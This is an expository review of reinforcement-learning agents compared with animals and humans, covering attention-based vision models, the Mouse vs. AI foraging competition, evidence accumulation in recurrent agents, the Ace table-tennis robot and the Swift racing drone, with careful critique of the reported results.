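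AttentionAgent's clearest advantage appeared when Tang and colleagues changed the scenery without retraining. With black bars down both sides of the CarRacing screen, it still scored 900, while the PPO agent fell to 615 and the world-model system to 166. But when they drew a second, fake lane beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with random noise, all ten of the patches it selected were noise, and its score fell to −58. Even an agent trained in the noise never attended to the road, though its score improved when it could keep more patches. Tang and colleagues say that their milder changes suited a method based on attention.

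### Newer systems

Glimpse models can now do much better than the early ones did. In *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe AdaptiveNN, which processes a shrunken version of the whole image and then fixates on small, sharp patches. They trained it to find specified digits among 6 to 10 scattered across an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It found exactly the right set about 90 per cent of the time, while the recurrent attention model and a successor generally did so no more than about 20 per cent of the time.

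Larger networks and the initial glance may account for part of this, but the reward has also changed. AdaptiveNN rewards each fixation according to how much it reduces the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimizes. If the loss falls from 1.5 to 0.9 after one fixation and to 0.8 after the next, the first fixation's immediate reward is six times the second's. The 2014 model would have given both the same reward at the end. AdaptiveNN also learns to predict the benefit of further fixations, and it stops when the prediction falls below a threshold. Users can raise or lower this threshold to suit the available computation without retraining the network.

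Comparisons with full-view networks have therefore shifted towards the amount of computation required. On photographs taken from moving cars, a conventional network needed about 76 billion operations per image to recognise traffic signs with 90 per cent accuracy, and AdaptiveNN matched that accuracy with 2.7 billion. In a benchmark where a language model controls a robot arm, adding AdaptiveNN cut the computation by a factor of 4.4 to 5.9 with no loss of performance.

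Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, gave a real robot arm a camera that turns like an eyeball. The camera sits at the base of the arm and covers 110 degrees at a time, but objects can lie anywhere along a much wider arc. For training, people operated the arm by remote control while a 360-degree camera recorded the scene. Because the recording covers every direction, a simulated eye can look somewhere different each time the same demonstration is replayed.

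The hand learns by imitation to predict the next second of the demonstrated movement from what the eye sees. The eye learns by RL and gets a higher reward the closer the hand's predicted path is to the demonstrated one. Pointing at the towel when the hand's prediction depends on seeing it therefore raises the eye's reward at that same step. This reward is much more informative than a game score, but it requires a person to demonstrate the task first.

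EyeRobot's advantage over a robot with a wrist camera depended on whether the task required searching. When the task was to pick up an eraser and put it on a shelf, the robot with the wrist camera succeeded every time and EyeRobot 60 per cent of the time. But when the experimenters moved the shelf by 40 centimetres after the robot had picked up the eraser, EyeRobot succeeded every time and the robot with the wrist camera 10 per cent of the time, because it couldn't search for the shelf. A robot with a fixed camera that saw the whole workspace never grasped the eraser, because the image lacked detail.

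In the hardest task, moving a towel into a bucket, some trials began with neither object in view. The eye swept back and forth until it found the towel, then turned to the bucket as the hand grasped the towel. The robot succeeded in 60 per cent of these trials. Its eye had earlier been rewarded just for finding objects, but a version without that training also succeeded in 60 per cent. The eye can therefore learn to search just by being trained to help the hand.

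### What the designers supplied

None of these systems learned gaze control from nothing. The table separates what training produced from what the designers fixed in advance.

| System | Learned | Built in |
|---|---|---|
| Sahni and Isbell | where to place the window; how to keep the map up to date | the window's size; a map laid out like the scene; surprise as the reward for looking |
| Querido and colleagues | where to centre the glimpse; game actions | a sharp centre and blurred surroundings; separate memories for gaze and action |
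| SUGARL (Shang and Ryoo) | which of 16 positions to view; motor actions | the reward for seeing the effects of one's actions; the jigsaw memory |
| AttentionAgent (Tang and colleagues) | which patches win the vote; game actions | the number of patches; passing on positions without contents |
| AdaptiveNN (Wang and colleagues) | where to fixate; how much another look would help | the first glance at the whole image; the size of a fixation |
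| EyeRobot (Kerr and colleagues) | where to turn the eye; when to switch targets | the fovea; an image network with earlier training; human demonstrations for the hand; time to search before moving |

Some of the built-in parts contribute a lot to the agents' performance. Shang and Ryoo set the weight of SUGARL's extra reward using either the scores of full-view agents or the highest possible score, neither of which an agent with a small view could have discovered for itself. In their ablation tests, this weighting improved the results significantly.

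EyeRobot's eye learned to centre its target without being programmed to, but it did so reliably only when it had a fovea. The fovea consists of four nested crops of the camera image, which Kerr and colleagues replaced with one evenly sharp image containing the same amount of data. In a task where the hand had to follow a moving button, this change raised the average error from 4.4 to 6.4 centimetres. The eye also stopped centring the button and only loosely kept it in view, and a cup placed nearby could draw it away.

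### Does the learned gaze resemble an animal's?

Wang and colleagues compared AdaptiveNN's fixations with human data from SALICON, a collection of photographs in which about 60 people viewed each image freely for five seconds. The data were collected online with a computer mouse instead of an eye tracker. The score measures how often the points where people looked fall inside the model's patches, scaled so that randomly placed patches score 0 and patches placed where one of the viewers looked score 1. AdaptiveNN scored above 1, although it had been trained only to classify other photographs. Fixed rules, and methods based on a classifier's most informative regions, scored between −0.1 and 0.4.

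The target combines the choices of 60 viewers, and any one viewer will sometimes look at something the others ignore, so a model can beat an individual by sticking to the popular places. A score above 1 therefore doesn't mean the model looks at pictures in a more human way than people do. The score also leaves out the order and timing of the fixations.

AdaptiveNN often picked out faces, hands and food, and Wang and colleagues infer that human-like looking can develop without innate biases towards such things. They may be right, but the training data already contained some human preferences, because people took the photographs and, as they note, photographers tend to centre what interests them.

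The evidence from games is thinner. Shang and Ryoo liken SUGARL's behaviour to human fixation and smooth pursuit, the continuous eye movement that follows a moving object. Its view stayed on the gunsight in a tank game and roughly followed the fighters in a boxing game. But the view had only 16 possible positions, so it could follow an object only in jumps, and Shang and Ryoo recorded no human eye movements for comparison. Querido and colleagues relied on their own sense of where a player would look. They judged their agent's gaze fairly human in Space Invaders, where it rested on the lower rows of enemies, but not in Pong, where they would have watched the ball. The agent behaved much the same way in both games, looking near the middle of the screen.

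A sensible search pattern may simply follow from the layout of the task. EyeRobot searched back and forth, as a person might for a lost towel, but the objects lay in an arc around a fixed arm, and almost any successful search of an arc would sweep from side to side. In a less humanlike mistake, the robot sometimes looked left, saw no towel, and reached for an average position on the right without looking there. Kerr and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrations, which contained fewer examples near the edges of the workspace.

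AttentionAgent is an even clearer case because its designers could trace particular habits to the games. In the shooting game it kept attending to the player's portrait at the bottom of the screen, which Tang and colleagues suspect it used as a fixed point for judging the distance of the fireballs. In CarRacing its patches clustered on the left side of the road. The car always drives anticlockwise around a closed track, so most bends go left. None of the milder changes that Tang and colleagues tried reversed the direction of the circuit. Reversing it would have shown whether the agent could find the bends or had only learned which side they were usually on.

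## Do trained agents see as reliably as animals?

AttentionAgent had trouble with a fake lane or noisy grass, but no animal has driven its race track, so we don't know whether an animal would have coped any better. The virtual meadow allows a more direct comparison, because experimenters tested both mice and agents in foggy and otherwise disturbed versions of it.

### Foraging in poor visibility

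Schneider and colleagues deliberately cluttered the meadow around the target with trees, shrubs and grass, and wind moves the leaves and their shadows. The target is a middle grey, about as bright as its surroundings. At the full distance of 0.77 metres, it covers 5.5 degrees of the visual field horizontally and 10 vertically, or roughly 14 by 25 pixels at the agent's resolution. It appears up to 30 degrees left or right of straight ahead, always in view, and the mouse or agent has five seconds to reach it. Mice and agents both begin with nearby targets, and the distance increases as their success rate passes 70 per cent. A mouse counts as an expert once it succeeds in 70 per cent of a session's trials at the full distance.

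The researchers turned the task into a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They released the clear meadow and a foggy one for training and kept three other disturbances secret. Competitors knew only that each one either added floating particles to the scene or changed how the program draws the image.

In the Mouse vs. AI competition, entrants could train their agents in fog for as long as they liked. According to the competition's training guide, the mice trained only in the clear scene before the experimenters tested them in the disturbed ones. Fog therefore tests how well a mouse generalises, whereas an agent may have seen it thousands of times. However, the mice's results are averages over six sessions, so the mice may have become familiar with the disturbances too.

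According to the competition's website, also titled Mouse vs. AI, the mice showed "only a modest drop in success" when visibility worsened. Schneider and colleagues report that the baseline agents often failed in conditions where mice still did well. These agents used PPO with one of four visual networks, which ranged from a single layer to the 18-layer ResNet-18 and included a design used earlier to predict the activity of mouse neurons. All four had trained in both the clear and the foggy scene, so lack of practice in fog can't explain their failures.

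An earlier comparison, *Uncovering behavioral strategies* (Schneider, 2025), had a similar result. Its agent, which had a two-layer visual network, moved and turned at speeds similar to the mice's and, like them, developed a preference for one side. But the mice dealt significantly better with noisy or ambiguous images "in most cases", so the close match in clear conditions was a poor predictor of performance in bad ones. None of these accounts gives the mice's success rates in each condition, so the size of the gap is impossible to judge.

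### The winning network

The robustness score is halfway between an agent's average success rate across all five conditions and its lowest rate in any one of them. An agent that succeeds in 95 per cent of trials in four conditions and 20 per cent in the fifth averages 80 per cent but scores 50. An agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of trials in every condition has the same average but scores 80.

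Pham and Dao won with a network that has only two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. They added two refinements. *Gating* multiplies each feature by a learned number between 0 and 1, so the network can turn down features that it finds unreliable. *Normalisation* subtracts a mean brightness from the image and divides the result by a measure of how much brightness varies. They also tried residual networks, a standard design for deep networks in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers. These are their results, in per cent:

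| Network | Average success | Lowest success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, 24 layers | 80.96 | 51 | 65.98 |
| Residual, 4 layers | 91.4 | 84 | 87.7 |
| Residual, 4 layers, with data augmentation | 72.6 | 47 | 59.8 |
| Two layers | 94.2 | 89 | 91.6 |
| Two layers, with recurrent memory | 92.8 | 87 | 89.9 |
| Two layers, with gating | 95.6 | 88 | 91.8 |
| Two layers, with gating and normalisation | 96.8 | 94 | 95.4 |

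The column headings follow the organisers' definitions, but Pham and Dao describe the two components differently. In their text, the first number is the success rate in standard conditions and the second is the success rate across the unfamiliar disturbances. The numbers themselves fit the organisers' version better. If each of the five conditions has 100 trials, the lowest rate must be a whole number and the average must be a multiple of 0.2. Six of the eight pairs of results that Pham and Dao report fit this pattern. (Schneider and colleagues give the number of trials per condition as 100 in one place and 500 in another, and the pattern suggests 100.)

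Pham and Dao treat the 30-point gap between the 24-layer network's two scores as a measure of how far it had memorised the training scenes. But on the organisers' definition, the network may have failed badly in only one of the five conditions. If its average was 80.96 and its lowest score was 51, it averaged about 88 in the other four.

Pham and Dao argue that small networks are more robust because they lack the capacity to memorise, and so have to learn features that still work when the scene changes. That may be part of the explanation, but most versions of their 16-layer network for the neural half of the competition scored between 89 and 91 on robustness, better than the four-layer residual network. Depth alone therefore can't explain why the 24-layer network did so badly. The networks also differed in their other components, and probably in how well the training suited them. A network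 that processed the image at several scales at once never learned the task in 500,000 steps, while the winning network trained for 1.75 million.

Data augmentation had a more surprising effect. This common remedy for brittle vision randomly alters the training images so that the network can't depend on one particular appearance. Pham and Dao added rain, fog and darkness, varied the brightness and contrast, and blanked out parts of the image. The four-layer network's score fell by almost 28 points. Even without its weakest condition, its average over the other four fell from about 93 to 79. Pham and Dao suspect that unrealistic images misled the network. Alternatively, the altered images may have made the task harder, so that the network needed longer to learn it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither implies that varied training is bad for vision in general.

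Normalisation seems to have helped, though it is less clear why. Pham and Dao say it makes the network insensitive to changes in overall brightness, but their formula uses a mean and spread collected during training. If the program freezes those values for the test, as is usual, a dark image still comes out dark. Removing differences in brightness would require calculating the mean and spread separately for each image.

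Chance might also explain part of the gain. With 100 trials per condition, the rise in the lowest success rate from 88 to 94 per cent is only about one and a half standard errors. The 0.2 points that Pham and Dao attribute to gating are well within the noise. They also report that normalisation without gating scores 91.6, the same as the plain network, which contradicts their statement that the two contributions roughly add up. The difference between lows of 51 and 94 per cent is far too large to be chance variation in the test trials, although a second training run of the deep network might have given a different result.

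Adding recurrent memory slightly lowered the score. Pham and Dao think it disrupted the spatial layout of the image. Memory may also have been of little use in this task, because the target is in view from the start and an agent that keeps heading towards it has nothing to recall.

It is still unclear whether the winning agent sees more reliably than a mouse. The organisers gave competitors the success rates of three expert mice in each condition, but neither their paper nor Pham and Dao's includes those figures. The 70 per cent success rate that qualifies a mouse as an expert cannot replace them, because it is only the minimum for admission to the experiment and applies only to the clear meadow.

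The winning agent learned by PPO, the same algorithm the baseline agents used, and by the organisers' definition it reached the target in at least 94 per cent of trials in every condition. The baselines' fragility was therefore not due to an inherent limit of learning from reward, at least in this meadow.

The task also gives mice little opportunity to move to a better view, which is one way they cope with a poor one. In an experiment at the Swiss university EPFL, described in *Mice actively seek better views to make visual decisions* (2026), mice walked freely in front of a screen. A camera tracked each animal, and the program redrew a three-dimensional scene from its current position. The mouse had to find a white teardrop, ignore a black one, and walk to the corresponding side of the arena. When the objects were partly hidden, the mice moved to places that gave them a more informative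 view, and they adjusted this behaviour to how much they could already see. In the meadow, the target is always in view at the start, and five seconds leave little time for a detour. The competition therefore mainly tests how well mice and agents use the view they have, not how well they would find a better one.

### Predicting the mouse's neurons

A network can succeed in fog without processing images as a mouse does. The other half of the competition compared the networks' visual processing with the mice's. While the mice foraged, the experimenters filmed their visual cortex through a microscope. The mice's neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active. The hidden test set covers nine sessions, about three hours in total, with more than 50,000 neurons in up to eight visual areas.

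The test measures neural alignment, or how well a linear formula predicts the activity of the mouse's neurons from the network's activity on the same video. The program compresses each layer's activity to 50 numbers per frame so that a large network can't score higher just by supplying more numbers. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, averaged across neurons, for the layer that does best. The rules prohibited training on neural data, so any resemblance had to come from the network's design or from learning to forage.

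Pham and Dao's best 16-layer network scored only 0.1517, and their two-layer network 0.1451. They describe the score as the proportion of variation explained, but the organisers define it as a correlation. For a single neuron, a correlation of 0.15 means that the formula accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in its activity. Some of the remaining variation is noise, and some depends on the mouse's movement and engagement with the task, which strongly affect activity in the visual cortex but can't be fully inferred from the video.

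Scores also vary considerably among versions of the same network. Two versions of the 16-layer network, each trained for almost exactly 200,000 steps, scored 0.1507 and 0.1470, a gap more than half as large as the one between the winner and the two-layer network. Still, all nine versions of the deep network beat the small one, so depth may well help a little. Part of the benefit could come from the scoring rule, which uses each network's best layer, because a deep network has more layers to choose from.

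After 60,000 training steps, the deep network scored 0.1467, about 97 per cent of its score after 1.14 million. If so little practice is enough, foraging may contribute less to the resemblance than the network's basic design does. A network with random weights would test this, but Pham and Dao report no score for one.

They suggest that the most robust network and the most mouse-like one differ because the visual cortex serves many purposes besides reaching a target. This is plausible. Suppose a neuron responds whenever the shadow of a branch sweeps across the grass. A forager doesn't need the shadow, and a small network may do better by discarding it, since shadows change with the light. But without information about the shadow, the network can't predict the neuron's response. A large network has room to retain such details, and retaining them raises its alignment score whether or not they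 help it find the target.

The two abilities can occur together, though. The small network in the neural comparison reached 96 per cent of the top score. It had trained for about 500,000 steps, so it was not the fully trained 95.4 per cent winner. The deep network was also fairly robust.

Conwell, Mayo and colleagues note in *Neural Regression, Representational Similarity, Model Zoology & Neural Taskonomy at Scale* that most earlier research found deep networks to be less consistent models of the mouse's visual cortex than of the primate's. Schneider and colleagues point out that researchers have usually taken their networks from object recognition, which matters a great deal to primates. Mouse vision seems to be more specialised for motion and navigation, which is partly why they chose a foraging task.

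### Deciding from noisy motion

Fog makes a whole scene harder to see, but vision can also be unreliable from moment to moment, so an observer does better by combining several glances than by relying on one. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, using a task that neuroscientists have long given to monkeys. *Psychlab* had already included a measure of visual acuity in 2018 for comparing agents with people.

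In the moving-dot task, some dots on a screen drift together to the left or right while others jump to random positions. The observer must decide which way the dots are drifting and when to answer. The experimenter sets the difficulty through the *coherence*, the probability that a dot drifts with the others instead of jumping. At 100 per cent the answer is obvious, and at 3.2 per cent the motion looks almost random.

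The agent received a 55-by-55-pixel image containing seven dots, along with the three previous frames. A convolutional layer extracted motion features and summed them over the whole image. A recurrent layer of 128 units then combined this information with a trace of earlier steps. At every step the agent could choose left, choose right or wait. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

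Primates seem to solve this task by *evidence accumulation*. They add up the evidence from successive moments and respond once the total reaches a threshold. Suppose each frame gives a number for how strongly the dots seem to be moving right, with negative numbers for left, and four frames give +2, −1, +3 and +2. The running totals are 2, 1, 4 and 6, so an observer with a threshold of 5 answers "right" on the fourth frame. An observer using an alternative strategy, *extrema detection*, keeps no total and responds only when a single frame reaches the threshold. With the same threshold, that observer would not have responded by the fourth frame.

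The agents were slower and less accurate when coherence was low, as monkeys and people are. They also traded speed for accuracy, and the discount factor $\gamma$ controlled the balance. Wispinski and colleagues built a simple accumulator by hand, which was right 80.3 per cent of the time after one step of motion, 86.2 per cent after two and 89.1 per cent after three. If an answer after one step is worth 0.803, an answer after two is worth $0.862\gamma$, because the reward arrives a step later. Waiting for the second step is therefore better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.93, and waiting for the third only if it is above about 0.97. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ should answer after the second step. As this calculation predicts, trained agents with a higher discount factor took longer and made fewer mistakes.

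Similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, so Wispinski and colleagues also examined activity inside the networks. About 75 per cent of the convolutional units responded in proportion to the motion at that moment, much as neurons do in a monkey's middle temporal area. About 73 per cent of the recurrent units built up their activity gradually, and faster when coherence was high, like neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, which many researchers believe accumulates the evidence. This comparison is looser than the one in the mouse competition, because the researchers compared the general pattern of activity with published recordings from monkeys and did not try to predict individual neurons.

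The agents also reversed some decisions before responding. The researchers fitted a simple decoder to predict whether the agent was choosing left or right from the activity of its recurrent units at the moment of response, then applied it to earlier moments in the trial. On some trials, the activity clearly favoured one side before the agent chose the other. These reversals were more common on difficult trials, and they corrected mistakes more often than they caused them. Recordings from monkeys show both patterns.

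In another version, the agents answered by moving a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow, and 13 people did a similar task with their own arms. Both people and agents sometimes started towards one target and swerved to the other. Among the people, these swerves were clearly more likely to correct an error than to introduce one. The evidence for the same pattern in the ten agents was much weaker and barely statistically significant ($p = 0.048$, one-tailed). The agents also responded much faster than the people, which is unsurprising because they had no nerve or muscle delays.

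Wispinski and colleagues also compare the agents' estimates of future reward with human confidence. People rated how sure they were after each answer, and the agents' estimates varied with difficulty in a similar way. This similarity is less impressive than it sounds, because training pushes the estimate towards the reward the agent actually gets. An agent that is right more often on easy trials will therefore learn to expect more reward on them.

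In one of two control experiments, the researchers replaced the recurrent layer with an ordinary one, so the network could no longer carry a running total from step to step. These agents learned faster than the originals, and their choices and response times followed similar patterns. But their activity jumped on the last step before the answer instead of building up over the trial, which suggests that they answered as soon as one sample of motion was strong enough. An observer who recorded only their behaviour could easily have concluded that they decided as primates do.

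This control also weakens one of the study's arguments. Wispinski and colleagues had treated accuracy above 80.3 per cent as a sign that an agent was combining several samples. The original agents reached 93.3 per cent, but the agents without recurrence also exceeded 80.3 per cent, because an agent that can choose when to answer can wait for an unusually clear sample. The main evidence for accumulation is therefore the gradual build-up of activity in the recurrent units.

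Wispinski and colleagues conclude that primate-like decisions emerge only with both noise and recurrence, and they see this as support for the theory that primates acquired the mechanism because they had to act on unreliable information. The experiment shows that reward can produce accumulation without anyone programming it in, but it is weaker evidence about primate history. As they acknowledge, many researchers consider accumulation the optimal solution to several tasks of this kind, so any sufficiently capable learner might arrive at it.

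For the other control, the researchers trained agents only on dots that all drifted together. Across the full range of coherence levels, these agents did no better on average than the hand-built accumulator with a single step of motion. They had never needed to gather more evidence, and did not start when the motion became unreliable. The main group of agents handled noise well, but they had practised on the same coherence levels used in the test. The mice in the meadow had trained on the task only in clear conditions and apparently lost little when visibility worsened, although they had been using their eyes for months before the first session.

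## Can trained agents control a body as well as animals and athletes?

The agents in the virtual meadow had no limbs to coordinate, so that task did not test control of a body. Some researchers have tested such control by building machines that compete with human athletes, and others by simulating an animal's body in detail and training a network to move it.

### A robot that plays table tennis

Sony AI, a research division of the Sony group, built a robot called Ace to play table tennis against skilled people. In matches in April 2025, Ace beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals it faced, according to Sony AI (2026). SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* defines an elite player as one with more than ten years' experience who has competed in regional or national championships in Japan. Ace won seven of 13 individual games against the elite players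 and one of seven against the professionals.

Spin is a large part of why the game is hard for a machine. It bends the ball's path and changes how it bounces, so a robot that measured only position would often misjudge where the ball was going. Nine fixed cameras locate the ball for Ace 200 times a second, to within millimetres and with a delay of about 10 milliseconds. Three other devices, which Sony calls gaze control systems, use swivelling mirrors to aim a telephoto lens at the ball. Their sensors register changes in the image instead of taking whole pictures, and they measure spin up to 700 times a second.

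The policy uses these measurements to move an arm with eight joints. In Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026), project leader Peter Dürr explains that competitive shots require at least eight: three to position the racket, two to angle it and three to give the shot speed and strength.

Ace learned its rally strokes by RL, entirely in simulation. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) explains that the training used a *privileged critic*. A critic is a network that estimates how much reward to expect, the $V_t$ in the policy-gradient formula. Ace's critic had perfect information about the situation, while the policy had only the kind of imperfect measurements it would get in a real match.

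Suppose a ball has more topspin than the sensors measure, and Ace's return misses the table. A critic with the same faulty measurement would have predicted a successful shot, so the update would penalise the stroke heavily. The privileged critic receives the ball's true spin and predicts a worse outcome, so the penalty is smaller. Over many shots, the policy gets a clearer signal about which movements help. Dürr says he didn't believe in the approach until he saw the results. The policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path without being given a method for either.

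The trained policy then controlled the real arm without any further learning on it. This relied on engineers making the simulator accurate. They modelled the ball's flight and its contact with the table and the racket, and corrected the models as play against stronger opponents exposed errors. For example, the simulator overestimated the drag on very fast shots, so a shot that landed on the table in simulation could fly too far in reality.

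A genetic algorithm, which is a type of evolutionary search, found Ace's serves without any RL. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes how the algorithm searched a large range of serving motions for ones with high spin and speed, and how engineers then discarded those that failed on the real robot. Serving was one of Ace's clearest advantages. It won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who together won only eight from theirs.

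Ace also learned little about how to outwit an opponent. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, distinguishes skill (how to move the joints) from tactics (where and how hard to hit within a rally) and strategy (how to plan a match), and says most of the RL went into skill. In the 2025 matches, the program varied Ace's play by sampling from a bank of different networks. A later version has one network that can play nine kinds of shot (three directions with three types of spin), and the program samples among these to make Ace less predictable. A good human player would instead try to pick the shot the opponent was least ready for. The aiming of the mirrors seems to be engineered too, so Ace doesn't test whether an agent can learn where to look.

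Reaction time may be the biggest difference between Ace and its opponents. Sony AI puts the delay between sensing and moving at 20.2 milliseconds for Ace and about 230 for elite players. A ball travelling at 10 metres a second covers 20 centimetres in the shorter time and 2.3 metres, most of the length of the table, in the longer. People therefore have to start a stroke based on a prediction. *Whole Body Model Predictive Control for Spin-Aware Quadrupedal Table Tennis* (2025) notes that they often watch the opponent's movements to estimate the spin. Ace can wait and measure the ball itself, so it doesn't need the same anticipation. Its wins are still good evidence of comparable task success.

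Ace also won points with a wider range of techniques than its human opponents, who scored mostly with fast topspin shots. Their winning shots tended to be stronger than their average ones, while Ace's were much like its ordinary shots. Ace also tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when it would do better to move back from the table. No one programmed this habit, and Dürr calls it "something that we don't particularly like". But Nature Asia (2026) reports that the former Olympic player Kinjiro Nakamura saw Ace play a shot he had never thought possible, and came to believe a person could play it too.

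In December 2025, an improved Ace beat two more elite players and one of two professionals. Sony AI then reported these results against eight professionals from February to April 2026:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | women's 195 | 100% | no |
| Shiomi, February | women's 32 | 75% | no |
| Shiomi, March | women's 32 | 100% | no |
| Kihara | women's 13 | 100% | yes |
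| Hirano | women's 5 | 100% | yes |
| Ono | men's 296 | 0% | no |
| Okano | men's 179 | 100% | no |
| Igarashi | men's 211 | 50% | yes |
| Ryuzaki | men's 99 | 33% | yes |

Sony AI concludes that Ace can consistently outperform professionals, which fairly describes its results against the women. But it won most of its matches against only one of the four men, and those matches had no external umpires. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with more power or a better serve might break through its defence. A few games ended 11–10, although international rules require a two-point lead.

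The robot, Ace, may have had an advantage because all eight professionals were new to playing it, whereas it had trained on shots from earlier matches, including some against professionals. Hirano said she couldn't play the usual mind games with it or tell where it would hit the ball. Shiomi did no better in her second session than in her first, but a few matches can't show how well people would adapt with regular practice.

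Ace's improvement also came only partly from better learning. Sony AI roughly doubled the size of the policy network, to about 4.5 million weights, and added a reward for moving early towards where Ace would hit the ball. But the engineers also made the robot more than 4 kilograms lighter, gave two joints stronger motors and cut the delay in detecting the ball to 8.5 milliseconds. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals, but it still can't match their most extreme spin.

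### Humanoids without eyes

Ace doesn't have to balance on two legs while it swings, but the robots that played table tennis at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing did. Twelve teams entered the Games' first official table tennis event in August 2026. *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat one from the University of Hong Kong 2–0 in the final.

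According to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), these robots got all their visual information about the game from ten motion-capture cameras around the table, eight overhead and two near the net. They had no cameras of their own. The makers of the robot that rallied with Ding Ning say it tracked the ball and worked out its own movements without human input, but the rally was part of the opening ceremony, so it is not evidence that the robot could win points against her.

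The organisers stressed that the competing robots chose their own shots, but a robot can do this without RL. The four-legged robot in *Whole Body Model Predictive Control for Spin-Aware Quadrupedal Table Tennis* holds the racket with an arm and has kept up rallies with a person of more than ten hits per player. It uses *model predictive control*, which repeatedly calculates the best next movements from an explicit model of the body. The robot's designers suggest adding RL for the footwork. The humanoid HITTER, described in *Un robot humanoide que juega al tenis de mesa bastante decentemente* (Alvy, 2025), already combines the two approaches. A mathematical planner predicts the ball's path and decides where to hit it, and a policy trained by RL moves the whole body. HITTER exchanged 106 consecutive shots with a person.

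### Racing with an onboard camera

One of the hardest parts of an animal's task is working out its own position from sensors that move with its body. Robots tracked by external cameras don't have to do this, but football robots with onboard cameras and racing drones do. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that used only its onboard sensors and computer to race three human champions.

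The course had seven square gates in a 75-metre lap, and the winner was the first to complete three laps. The human pilots steered by remote control while watching video from their drones' cameras, and had a week to practise on the course. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, so neither side had a stronger drone, which is rare in contests between people and machines.

Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its 15 wins in 25 races are only about one standard error above an even split, so they don't establish on their own that Swift was the better racer. Its fastest race, half a second quicker than the best human time, is stronger evidence.

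Most of Swift's perception is separate from the policy. One program estimates the drone's movement from its camera and an *inertial sensor*, which measures acceleration and rotation. This estimate drifts, so a neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera image, and another program uses them with a map of the course to correct the estimated position. The policy receives 31 numbers instead of the image: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate and four for its own previous action. It outputs four numbers, which set the total thrust and the rate of rotation around each axis.

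Kaufmann and colleagues trained this policy in simulation with PPO, the policy-gradient method that also trained the agents in the virtual meadow. They used this reward:

$$r_t = \lambda_1(d_{t-1}-d_t) + \lambda_2 e^{\lambda_3\delta^4} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate, so the first term rewards progress. The second term rewards the agent for keeping the gate in view, which improves its estimate of its position, and $\delta$ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and the centre of the gate. The third term encourages smooth commands, the last subtracts 5 for a crash, and the constants $\lambda$ weight the terms. As in several of the hard-attention systems, the designers chose what the agent should look at. Even so, Swift turned to face the next gate later than the human pilots did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it had learned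 to rely on its inertial sensor and other features of the surroundings during some manoeuvres.

RL in an idealised simulator wasn't enough. Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone on the real course for about 50 seconds and used motion capture to record how its sensors and movements differed from the simulated ones. They then added these errors to the simulator and trained Swift's policy further. They also tested alternatives in simulation, including two policies trained by RL without this correction and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. All the alternatives completed the course under ideal conditions, where the conventional controller was the fastest. None completed a single lap when the sensors were noisy or the aerodynamics realistic. Giving the alternatives the same data on sensor noise improved their performance, but only Swift completed the whole course reliably.

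Swift had some advantages over the pilots. It took 40 milliseconds to act on what it sensed, while expert pilots take 220 on average. It also took off 120 milliseconds earlier on average, which could account for about a quarter of its half-second lead. And it could sense its own acceleration, which the pilots could not feel from the ground. But the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

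The pilots coped better with trouble. They could carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, and changes in lighting affected them less. They could also slow down when they had a safe lead, while Swift had no information about its opponent's position and always flew for the fastest expected time. Four of Swift's ten losses followed a collision with the other drone, four followed a collision with a gate, and only two happened because Swift was slower.

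Drone racing is also an odd test of evolved ability, since people did not evolve to fly. The pilots steered an unfamiliar machine using general abilities of sight, hand control and learning.

### Simulated animals that copy real ones

Unlike drone pilots, flies evolved to fly. In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fruit fly from microscope images of a real one. It has 67 body parts and 102 *degrees of freedom*, the independent ways the body and its joints can move. A physics program calculates the effects of gravity and contact with the ground, and approximates the forces of the air on the wings.

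Vaxenburg and colleagues trained two networks to imitate real flies, one to fly this body and the other to walk it. They extracted the path of the body and the movements of the wings or legs from video of real flies. At each step, the network receives the change in position and orientation needed to follow the real fly's path, and it earns more reward the more closely the simulated body and limbs match the real ones. The training data contained about 64 minutes of walking and only about 43 seconds of flight.

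Training an agent to imitate recorded movement is still RL, because a video shows where a leg goes but not the motor commands that move it, and the network has to find those by trial and error. But a reward for matching the recording gives the agent far more guidance than a reward for reaching a goal. An agent rewarded only for crossing a table might hop, crawl on three legs or roll. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of simulated bodies, notes that solutions found by exploration alone may look unnatural. If an imitating agent walks like a fly, its gait is not evidence that RL discovers the same movements as evolution, because the researchers gave it the evolved movements to copy.

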